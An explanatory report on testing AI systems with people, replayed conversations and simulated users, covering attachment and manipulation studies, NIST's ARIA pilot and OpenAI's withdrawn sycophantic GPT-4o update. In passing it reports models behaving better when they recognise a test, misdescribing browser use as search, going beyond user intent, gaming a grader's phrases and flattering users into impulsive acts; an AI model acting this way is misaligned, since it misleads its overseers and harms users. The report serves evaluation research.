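Researchers can use findings from a month-long trial to build cheaper automated tests. They first expose people to several known levels of a behaviour and measure the effects. They then write scoring rules for the behaviour and have a language model score the responses given at each level to a fixed set of prompts. When a new model answers the same prompts, its score shows which of the tested levels it most resembles.

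Kirk and colleagues did this with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model matched a strength of +0.28, approaching the +0.5 at which attachment peaked. A developer could use the strength a model matches to decide whether it needs a new study with people, but would need the whole curve relating attachment to strength. A model that matched +1 would look worse than one that matched +0.5 but would probably cause less attachment.

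This method assumes that two models with the same score affect people in the same way, which the trial did not test. Making Llama friendlier also made it agree with users more often, much like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. This agreement might have caused part of the attachment, in which case a friendly model that contradicts people would have a different effect. The scores also came from single replies, while attachment develops over weeks.

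Testing for manipulation is harder to automate. Akbulut and colleagues' automated judge was 95% accurate on clear examples, but agreed with two human raters only 57% of the time on a set weighted towards difficult ones. Experts agreed with the judge more than with ordinary raters, but not closely with either. Using simulated users also raised the rate of manipulative replies, from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which used automated tests, found that models' rankings on one task did not carry over to others. A single manipulation score would therefore be a poor basis for choosing the safer of two models.

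OpenAI's researchers compared their automated measures of emotional use with survey answers from about 400 users. People who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations that the measures flagged. This supports the measures but does not show that they predict harm. Some of them also detect the model's style more than the user's response. In the trial, the engaging voice expressed more affection than the neutral one, but users did not consistently express more affection in return.

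For a stronger check, evaluators could use the test scores to predict how attached people will become to different models, then randomly assign people to models with low, middle and high scores and see whether attachment differs as predicted. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, detecting a six-point difference between two models with 80% power takes about 390 people per model. Developers can afford a study of that size occasionally, but not for every update. Repeating the check matters most when a model gains a voice or a memory, reaches a new group of users, or scores outside the range that researchers tested with people. Developers who train a model to score well on the test should also repeat the check, because the model may stop using the phrases that the judge looks for but still affect users in the same way.

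### Protecting participants

These experiments deliberately expose people to something that may harm them, so researchers have to limit the possible harm before they start. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. They used invented funds and supplements, limited the stakes to small bonuses, and tested their more aggressive instructions only on simulated users. Kirk and colleagues had participants choose from fixed lists of topics.

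Screening can exclude people who are at particular risk. The ChatGPT trial required participants to be over 18 and fluent in English, while most of its other published exclusion rules protected the quality of the data. Researchers studying dependence could also ask applicants about recent crises and direct those who report one to help instead of enrolling them. Such screening makes the study safer, but the results apply to a less vulnerable group than the product's users.

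Consent is fairly straightforward in a dependence study, because researchers can explain the daily conversations and ask permission to analyse them. OpenAI's researchers argue that users of the public service should also know about experiments on emotional well-being and opt in, which rules out silent A/B tests. Manipulation studies cannot be fully open, because people who know the model is trying to manipulate them will be on guard. Akbulut and colleagues told some participants they were trying out an investment or health platform. Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation, then had to take a quiz to show they had understood.

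Longer studies also need ways to stop if participants are being harmed. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers, but people pressed it only for technical problems. Fang and colleagues monitored daily use for extremes and found no use that alarmed them. These results are reassuring about sudden distress, but someone growing attached may be enjoying it and see nothing to report. Researchers could therefore decide in advance what rise in weekly loneliness or dependence scores would lead them to contact a participant or withdraw them from the study.

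Both dependence studies ended with an off-boarding procedure. Kirk and colleagues held weekly debriefings during the trial, then explained the purpose of the research and gave participants material on relationships with AI. Fang and colleagues included mental health resources in the consent form and at the end of every survey. Following up with participants some weeks later would also be sensible, since they may miss the chatbot only after losing access to it.

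Even with these precautions, researchers could hardly justify assigning children to a manipulative model, or a person in crisis to one designed to deepen attachment. Both dependence trials enrolled only adults. An ethics board might approve a study of teenagers using an ordinary assistant with their parents' consent, but such a study would not show how teenagers respond to the designs that cause most concern. Kirk and colleagues cite lawsuits over the deaths of young users and a survey that found AI companionship use as high as 70% among US teenagers. Evaluators have to rely on less direct evidence for children and people in crisis, and a good result among paid adult volunteers should not count as evidence that a product is safe for these groups.

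## Using past conversations and simulated users in place of people

Evaluators look for substitutes when a study with people would be unethical, too slow to repeat for every update, or too small to catch a rare error. Studies with people are also expensive, even for ordinary tasks. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), Dou, Galley and colleagues report spending $5.33 to $6.50 on each conversation in which a person worked with an AI assistant on a maths problem or a document. A conversation cost about ten cents when a language model played the person.

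Developers can analyse logs of past conversations, replay those conversations with a new model, or use simulated users:

| | Log analysis | Replay | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the user's messages | Real users | Real users | A language model |
| Which model answers | One already in use | The new model, for one reply | The new model, throughout |
| What it can show | What people ask, and how they respond to an existing model | How often the new model's next reply has a known fault | How a whole conversation with the new model might go |
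| What it leaves open | What the new model will do | What the user would do next | Whether real users would behave the same way |

### Analysing logs

To analyse logs, researchers define a behaviour, have a language model label a large sample of conversations, and count how often the behaviour occurs. Of the three substitutes, only logs contain a real person's response to the system. Researchers can use them to find, for example, that users often repeat their question after a certain kind of answer, but it is difficult to tell why, because the users who receive that kind of answer may have asked harder questions.

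Logs also omit some users and conversations. OpenAI's researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, but only from users who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues list further exclusions, including temporary chats, business customers and any conversation with an attached file. A patient's question about a photographed prescription, for example, would be missing from such a sample.

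The choice of dates also matters. The rate of a typical unwanted behaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this variation, but a single week of logs is still a poor baseline.

### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays old conversations to forecast what a new model will do. The procedure has five steps:

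1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent traffic, remove identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They delete the old model's reply and have the unreleased model write a new one.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. A language model labels each reply for known kinds, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
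5. After release, the researchers apply the same labels to real traffic and compare.

The main test covered 20 unwanted behaviours in GPT-5.4, and further tests covered earlier releases. When the frequency of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, replay predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. In the 13 changes of this size that both methods covered, replay was right in 12 and the usual test in 7.

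The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. OpenAI warns that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 in 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which they have since reduced. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

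Replay predicted only 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours more accurately than an assumption that nothing would change, and the planned statistical test showed no overall advantage. Eleven behaviours changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay was more accurate for 8 of those. Replay therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently, which is when reviewers most need a warning, although they cannot know beforehand which behaviours will change. The researchers revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had seen the results.

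Replay has a clear advantage in realism, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 finished conversations and asked whether each came from a test, it labeled 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real traffic as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing homework. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed, so developers should repeat this check too.

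Replay can also detect errors too rare for any usability test to find. OpenAI puts the limit at errors that occur about once in 200,000 messages. By the formula for small usability tests, about 600,000 replies would give a 95% chance of seeing such an error at least once. Replay would still probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, so red teaming remains necessary.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI had another language model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and records of similar actions, a model asked to pick the real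 session out of a pair was right only about half the time. OpenAI later replayed internal sessions with GPT-5.6. In tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 tended to go beyond what the user intended more than GPT-5.5 did.

Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's logs, but they can use the public WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The replays correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but not accurate enough to settle a close comparison.

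### What replay misses

In a replay, the user never answers the new model. Suppose a man asks the medication assistant about ibuprofen, and the new model asks whether he takes anything else. A grader would rightly approve of this reply. But the replay ends there, so nobody learns whether he would say that he takes warfarin, ignore the question, or give up and take the ibuprofen.

Past conversations used to test a new model also contain replies from an older model. If the new model is friendlier, users might confide more from the start and reach topics that never came up in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were forecasting faults in single replies. Their result provides little evidence about over-reliance or emotional dependence, which develop in the user.

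### Building a simulated user

A simulated user can respond to the system under test during a conversation. To build one, researchers give a language model a goal, some background and instructions to behave like a person. The background must include facts that the system doesn't have, such as which medicines the user has at home, and the simulated user should reveal them gradually, as a person would. Afterwards, another model rates the conversation or checks whether the user reached the goal.

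Simulated users given only basic instructions are unconvincing. In the maths tutoring task in *SimulatorArena*, people wrote an average of about 16 words per message and simulated users wrote almost 90. Dou and colleagues therefore added profiles drawn from real conversations. A profile could describe how well the person understood each mathematical concept, how they gave feedback and whether they made grammatical mistakes, and could set a range for message length.

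This produced some of the best agreement so far between simulated and human ratings. The researchers compared people's ratings of nine AI models, based on 909 conversations, with ratings from simulated conversations. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents.

These correlations compare group averages, such as one model's average rating on problems of one difficulty, so they do not show that a simulated user can predict an individual's experience. The profiles also came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulation was meant to match, and a developer with a new kind of product would not have such conversations yet. More detailed profiles did not always work better. For tutoring, a full profile did worse than one that described only how the person interacted.

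### More helpful than real customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked 451 people to play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users, with the same AI agent providing the service.

The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once. One might open with a full name, email address, order number and date, whereas a person would ask for help with "a return under Sarah". The simulated customers were also more uniform and polite than people. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of messages from people. When something went wrong, people sometimes complained that it was ridiculous, while simulated customers tended to politely try another approach.

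All this made the tasks easier for the agent, which completed 63.6% of them with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers also rated the quality of the interaction more favourably than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic as customers. Telling one model how people behave made it resemble them more in some ways but less overall.

Simulated users can also bias results against the system. In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, the model produced manipulative replies more often with simulated users than with people. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that the bias is always in the same direction and adjust for it.

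### When averages agree and individuals do not

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a shopping agent on 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They defined the levels by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with people in the United States was close, at 45.2%, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, but with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be chance, because the researchers chose those tasks for their failures in just five simulated runs.

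The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap between real and simulated success was 20.3 percentage points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent itself also served AAVE speakers worse, which a test with only simulated users would have hidden.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared people with simulated versions of themselves. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using that person's background and stated values. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as people did, and the two groups' strength of preference for each model had a correlation of 0.98. This is encouraging, but the correlation is based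 on only four models.

Simulated users predicted individual preferences poorly, choosing their human counterpart's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so human inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. Simulated users also chose the model listed first in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%, while people showed little preference for any position. If the order had not been randomised, this bias alone could have determined the ranking.

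People also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news, while simulated users tended to stick to safe topics such as work-life balance. The simulated conversations lost the most variety when they were about emotional wellbeing, where an evaluator would most want to hear from unusual users. When a person became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, but it flattered slightly less when a simulated user did the same. A test with simulated users could therefore pass a model that would drift into mutual flattery with real people.

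*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes an experiment comparing methods of learning a person's writing style, run first with GPT-4o playing writers with particular tastes and then with people. The results were very different, partly because real people settled for text that was good enough. The researchers suspect that their design exaggerated the difference. The Oxford trial of medical advice also found that simulated patients predicted real users poorly.

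### Newer simulators

Many of these studies used GPT-4o, which is now old, and researchers have begun to train models to act as users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that ratings from these trained models track human ratings in the *SimulatorArena* conversations better than ratings from models that are only instructed to act as users. But the four specialized models that Zhou and colleagues tested behaved no more like people than the best general models did.

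Researchers can also use a steering vector, as in the trial of friendly and distant models, to make a simulated user behave less like an assistant. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), this raised human raters' average score for brevity, informality and gradual release of information from 2.23 to 3.77 out of 5. The raters judged single requests, so the scores don't show whether a test with these simulated users would give the same result as a test with people.

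Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, and an assistant may learn to do well only with the simulator used in training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that testing assistants with unfamiliar simulators reproduced a gap seen in a study with people. Developers should therefore use different simulators for training and for the release test.

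### Automated usability testing

An AI agent that can operate a computer can try out an interface and report problems. Gao, Reinecke and colleagues trained agents to do this in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026). They generated working copies of popular websites and had a coding model damage some of them, for instance by making actions hard to undo. The agents explored each site for up to 50 steps and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Training rewarded them for scoring the damaged version lower.

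The best agent scored 0.632 for planted defects and 0.607 for designers' preferences, on a measure where 1 means that the scores perfectly separate better sites from worse ones. Untrained agents performed close to chance, and some did worse than chance. The 17 designers often disagreed (their agreement was 0.308, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so no agent could have matched them all. They were also comparing similar copies of the same site, which is harder than spotting an obviously bad design.

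The agent's written criticisms were less reliable on real websites than on generated ones. On a scale where 1 means every criticism was valid, training raised the score from 0.44 to 0.62 on generated sites, but only from 0.37 to 0.39 on real ones. Some criticisms described the agent's own difficulties, such as failing to get past a login check. A design team could use the criticisms to decide where to look, much as it would use those of an inexperienced inspector.

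Agents may predict how much effort a task takes people better than they predict whether people will succeed. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 84 tasks in text-based programs to an agent and six experienced users. The agent succeeded in 82.9% of its runs and people in 76.4% of first attempts, but often on different tasks. The correlation between their success rates across tasks was only 0.35, with a confidence interval that included zero. The correlation was 0.77 for the number of keystrokes, and 0.62 between the length of the agent's reasoning and the time people took. Evaluators could use an agent to find the most laborious tasks, then watch people attempt those.

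### Deciding when a substitute may stand in

Evaluators can decide how far to trust a substitute by running it alongside people on a sample:

1. Decide what the substitute has to predict and how large an error would change the release decision.
2. Choose tasks from every main use, both easy and hard, and recruit people from the groups that will use the system. If some human conversations serve to improve the simulator, keep others for checking it, as Zhou and colleagues advise.
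3. Give people and the substitute the same tasks with the same versions of the system.
4. Compare the averages, the spread of behaviour and the ranking of versions, both overall and for each group of users.
5. Use the substitute only for the purposes it passed, and repeat the comparison after each major model change.

Suppose a developer tests three versions of the medication assistant with 100 people and 100 simulated users each, all of whom have warfarin in the cupboard. The figures are invented:

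| Version | People who mention warfarin | Simulated users who mention it |
|---|---|---|
| A: answers immediately | 50% | 85% |
| B: asks if there is anything else it should know | 58% | 88% |
| C: asks which other medicines the user takes | 80% | 98% |

The averages for people and simulated users differ widely. With version C, one person in five fails to mention the drug, compared with one simulated user in 50. The gap also varies, from 35 points for A to 18 for C, so no single correction would fix it. Both sets of results rank the versions in the same order, but the human results separate only C from the others. The human results for A and B differ by 8 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so a simulator that reversed those two might also be right.

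This developer could use simulated users to discard weak wordings before recruiting anyone, but would need to test with people to estimate how many users remain at risk. Simulated users may also vary less than people do. If people mention one to six relevant facts and simulated users always mention five or six, the simulation never tests how the assistant handles someone who mentions only one or two.

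A major change to any part of the test calls for a new comparison. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the shopping agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. A developer that upgraded its simulator and its product together could mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the product. Using several simulators reduces dependence on any one, but they may share the same faults.

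Replay is easier to check because evaluators can compare its forecasts with the real rates after each release, without recruiting anyone. The check comes too late for that release, but it helps reviewers judge which forecasts to trust next time. When evaluators simulate children or people in crisis, they often have no human results to compare with. A failure in simulation is still a reason to fix the system, but evaluators can learn little from a pass about how real users in these groups would fare.

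## Combining studies of people with technical safety tests in a release decision

Shortly before a release, reviewers may have a benchmark score, a list of red-team findings, recordings of a dozen usability sessions and the results of a randomized trial. These measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. They are more useful if evaluators order the tests so that they can use the results of each to plan the next, and if everyone has agreed beforehand which results would stop the release.

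### The order of testing

Benchmarks come first because they cost little to run and can rule out a model that plainly isn't good enough. Evaluators should use them to set a minimum score rather than to choose among the models that pass. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them, so a company that kept only its top scorer might discard the version that works best with patients. Researchers can also collect the model's real mistakes on benchmarks and plant them in a later reliance test.

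Red teaming comes next, and shows which failures are possible but not how often they happen, since the testers are trying to cause them. The team fixes the dangerous failures before any volunteer uses the system and turns some of the others into test scenarios. For example, if a red-teamer finds that a medication assistant stops asking about other medicines when the user seems hurried, the usability test can include a participant in a hurry.

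Studies of people then show what happens in ordinary use. Small usability tests should come before reliance tests and randomized trials, because redesigning the interface halfway through a trial spoils it. Designers can try early prototypes on a few people much sooner. A/B tests and staged releases come last because they expose the public to the system.

Evaluators should also use the results of studies with people to improve benchmarks, which cost less to run. Many people in the Oxford trial left out symptoms, so evaluators could write benchmark questions with the same gaps and use them on every later model. But a good result from volunteers does not cancel a red-team finding, because if nobody in a trial got past a safeguard, probably nobody tried to.

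### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests each application in three ways. Model testing checks whether it does what its developer claims. In red teaming, testers try to break its safeguards, and in field testing, people put it to everyday use. Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

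Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out three harmless scenarios that stand in for more serious risks:

- TV Spoilers: the application discusses a series without revealing anything after a chosen episode. This stands in for protecting dangerous information, such as information about biological materials.
- Meal Planner: it suggests food that suits the user's diet and allergies. This stands in for the risk that a system works less well for some groups of people.
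- Pathfinder: it plans a trip. This stands in for confidently stated falsehoods.

The stand-ins are reusable and let NIST test safeguards without putting anyone at risk. But developers put far more work into protecting dangerous biological information than into preventing television spoilers, so how well an application withholds spoilers may be a poor guide to how well it withholds information about weapons.

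For the meal planner, model testing used eight fixed prompts about a Fourth of July barbecue, including requests for a vegetarian version and one safe for someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to make the application recommend a forbidden ingredient or refuse a harmless request, and NIST counted both as violations. Field testers planned a meal of their own and stopped when they felt they had enough information. They then rated the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, reported whether any advice had conflicted with their diet, and said how likely they were to cook the meal. The last question measures intention, which is closer to behaviour than satisfaction is.

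Separately, seven annotators judged the conversations for violations, outdated or superfluous information and unnatural dialogue, among other things. NIST (2025) counts 508 annotated dialogues in its full report.

#### How the measurement trees work

NIST combined the annotators' judgments with the testers' answers in a measurement tree, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, define as a structure in which each point summarizes the points below it. The calculation has five steps:

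1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.
2. For each question, combine the answers from all the conversations.
3. Combine the questions into one score for annotators and one for testers.
4. Average those two scores for each kind of testing. Model testing has only the annotators' score, because no user took part.
5. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

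Most of the combining uses the mean, but the field testers' questionnaires use the median. Greenberg and colleagues worked through three examples, each with a different application and task:

| Risk score, from 0 to 10 | Travel planning | TV spoilers | Meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing: annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
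| Field testing: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's overall score comes entirely from the scripted prompts, although its field testers were fairly content. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users missed problems that annotators noticed, the application handles scripted prompts badly, or the prompts don't resemble real use. The detailed scores are some evidence against the first explanation, because annotators also rated the field conversations as less risky on four of the five questions they answered about both kinds of conversation. On basic functioning, the risk score was 9.00 for the scripted conversations and 1.88 for the field conversations.

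An evaluation needs annotators as well as users because users may not recognize some violations, such as a spoiler for a series they haven't seen or, in a medical application, a wrong dose. For spoilers, annotators gave the field conversations a violation score of 3.26, while the median field tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any.

#### What the pilot was too small to show

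The pilot showed that evaluators can put all this evidence in one structure and trace a high score back to its source. It also revealed unnatural dialogue, superfluous content and violations across the examples. But the questionnaire data came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. Even if all 19 field testers had used the same application, a problem would have had to affect at least 15% of users for them to have a 95% chance of revealing it. Nineteen people are also too few to determine whether demographic groups differ in their actual and perceived exposure to AI-generated information, which was a question in the evaluation plan.

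The scores have no margins of error, and each application in the examples did a different task, so Greenberg and colleagues warn against ranking the applications. They also acknowledge that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. Taking the highest of three results prevents a good score from offsetting a bad one, but it also lets a chance result in the smallest sample determine the total.

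The annotators' judgments were uncertain too. Before NIST calibrated them, 29% of the clear yes-or-no judgments recorded a violation. Afterwards, 18% did, though the calibrated set was smaller and may have had a different mix of conversations. NIST also chose which questions would count towards validity only after testing, and plans to choose them at the design stage in future.

GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA does not certify applications. The pilot set no score at which an application would be unfit for release, so a company that wants to use the method has to set one itself. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives.

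### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's tests of an update to GPT-4o gave conflicting results, and the company relied on the wrong ones. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

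OpenAI had four kinds of evidence before the launch:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Aimed mostly at malicious users, with some questions on topics such as suicide; no test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by internal experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off or worried about its tone; nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
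| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to decide whether some testers' impressions justified holding back an update that had scored well. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

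The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

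The A/B test seems to have shown correctly that people liked the update, so a larger test would probably only have made OpenAI surer of that. The company needed to measure something else, such as whether the model agreed with bad plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In hindsight, the expert testers seem to have been right to worry, but OpenAI's account covers only one launch. It does not include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so we cannot judge from it how reliable such impressions are. Still, the case shows that ignoring them without further investigation is risky.

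#### What OpenAI promised and what later system cards show

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated and A/B tests, and in some cases offer interested users an optional "alpha" test. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

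OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI was therefore using A/B tests to look for a fault as well as to find out what people preferred. It had also used a sycophancy score to train the model, so some of the improvement may reflect what the grader rewards. The A/B results are more reassuring because they come from real conversations.

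OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's default model in August without knowing how it would do on tests for emotional reliance and mental health, which came later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results. In difficult conversations, 51% of the August version's replies met the policy on emotional reliance and 27% met the policy on mental health. The version released in October scored 98% and 93%. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August scores greatly exaggerate how often replies broke these policies in ordinary use.

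By November both tests were part of the review before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on emotional reliance. The A/B results also suggested a decline, though with low confidence. OpenAI released the model and kept investigating. That may have been reasonable for a small and uncertain decline, but the addendum doesn't give a score that would have blocked the release.

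OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. It has no section on sycophancy or on expert testers' impressions, although OpenAI may have considered both without publishing the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before employees could use it. OpenAI introduced these tests as a precaution for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence that the company would now stop a launch over sycophancy.

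Most of these additions grade the model's replies. They would probably catch another update like the one in April 2025, but they do not measure whether users become more dependent or make worse decisions.

### Trials that take longer than the release schedule

Developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial, which tested whether AI helped novices complete a set of laboratory tasks, ran for eight weeks and found no significant effect. One of its organizers, writing for METR, reports that companies launched four new frontier models in that time. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

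The METR author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, cost an estimated $2.9 million. AI companies could share the cost of trials, or government institutes could run them. Much of the work on a first trial goes into designing tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting, so a permanent team could run later trials faster.

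One proposal is to run such trials separately, perhaps twice a year, instead of fitting them into each release. Developers would still run benchmarks on every model, and the trials would check what the benchmark scores mean for real people. If a trial found that a model with a certain score gave novices little help, reviewers could be less worried about a new model with a similar score. A model with a much higher score would fall outside the range the trial had tested. Two trials a year would provide few points of comparison, but each could include several models. According to the proposal, adding a model is straightforward once participants have been recruited, though dividing the same people among more models leaves fewer in each group.

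This works only if the company can meaningfully reverse the release. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards. The METR author accepts a few months of higher risk if misuse is unlikely, but not if the possible harm in those months is intolerable or the next trial is too far away. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so it would need to run the trial before release. Safeguards also take months to build, so the author wants them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

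Withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already caused. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o within days, but this did not help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped taking a medicine because the model encouraged it. Reviewers should therefore ask how much harm a model could do before they notice a problem, as well as how quickly they can withdraw it.

Most studies with people are faster and cheaper than a laboratory trial. The Oxford researchers paid their participants about £2,900 in total, not counting platform fees and the researchers' own time. A company that has its scenarios, answer key and ethical approval ready could repeat such a trial within weeks.

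### A release plan for a health assistant

Suppose a company wants to release a new version of an assistant that answers the public's questions about symptoms and medicines. The company runs the model on its own servers and can restore the old version within a day. The plan might look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Question | Method | Time | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
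| Does it recommend dangerous doses? | 3,000 written cases with answers from pharmacists | 2 days | Any dangerous dose |
| Have known faults become more common? | Replay of past conversations | 3 days | A serious fault at least twice as common as in the old version |
| Can someone use it to cause harm? | Red teaming by clinicians and security testers | 2 weeks | A repeatable way to get advice on a fatal overdose |
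| Where do users go wrong in critical tasks? | Usability test with 15 people and staged emergencies | 1 week | A participant plans something dangerous and the team has not fixed the cause |
| Do users accept wrong doses? | Reliance test with 300 people, each shown one planted dangerous dose among right answers | 1 week | More than 20% might accept it, going by the upper end of the 95% confidence interval |
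| Do people choose the right level of care as often as they would without it? | Randomized trial against usual sources, 1,540 people per group | 3 weeks | The confidence interval includes a fall of more than 5 percentage points |
| Does regular use make people more dependent? | Four-week comparison with the old version, 390 people per group | 5 weeks, alongside other tests | The confidence interval includes a rise of more than 6 points out of 100 |
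| Do problems appear in real use? | Release to 1% of users | 2 weeks | A serious injury linked to its advice pauses the release |

If the assistant gave a dangerous dose in one out of 1,000 cases, it would have a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 written cases without giving one. After fixing a failure, the company should test with new cases, because the repaired model may have learned the old ones.

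The trial needs 1,540 people per group. That gives it an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point fall, assuming the assistant makes no difference and about 43% of people choose correctly, as in the Oxford study. Paying participants at the Oxford rate would cost about £7,000. A smaller trial would be more likely to block a harmless assistant, so the company has a reason to recruit enough people.

Written cases, replay and red teaming can all run during the first two weeks. The usability test takes the third week, and the reliance test and randomized trial can run together in weeks four to six. The dependence study has to start in the first or second week with a nearly finished version. The limited release could begin after about six weeks, or later if the team has to fix something and repeat a test. If the fix changes the assistant's tone or memory, the dependence results may no longer apply.

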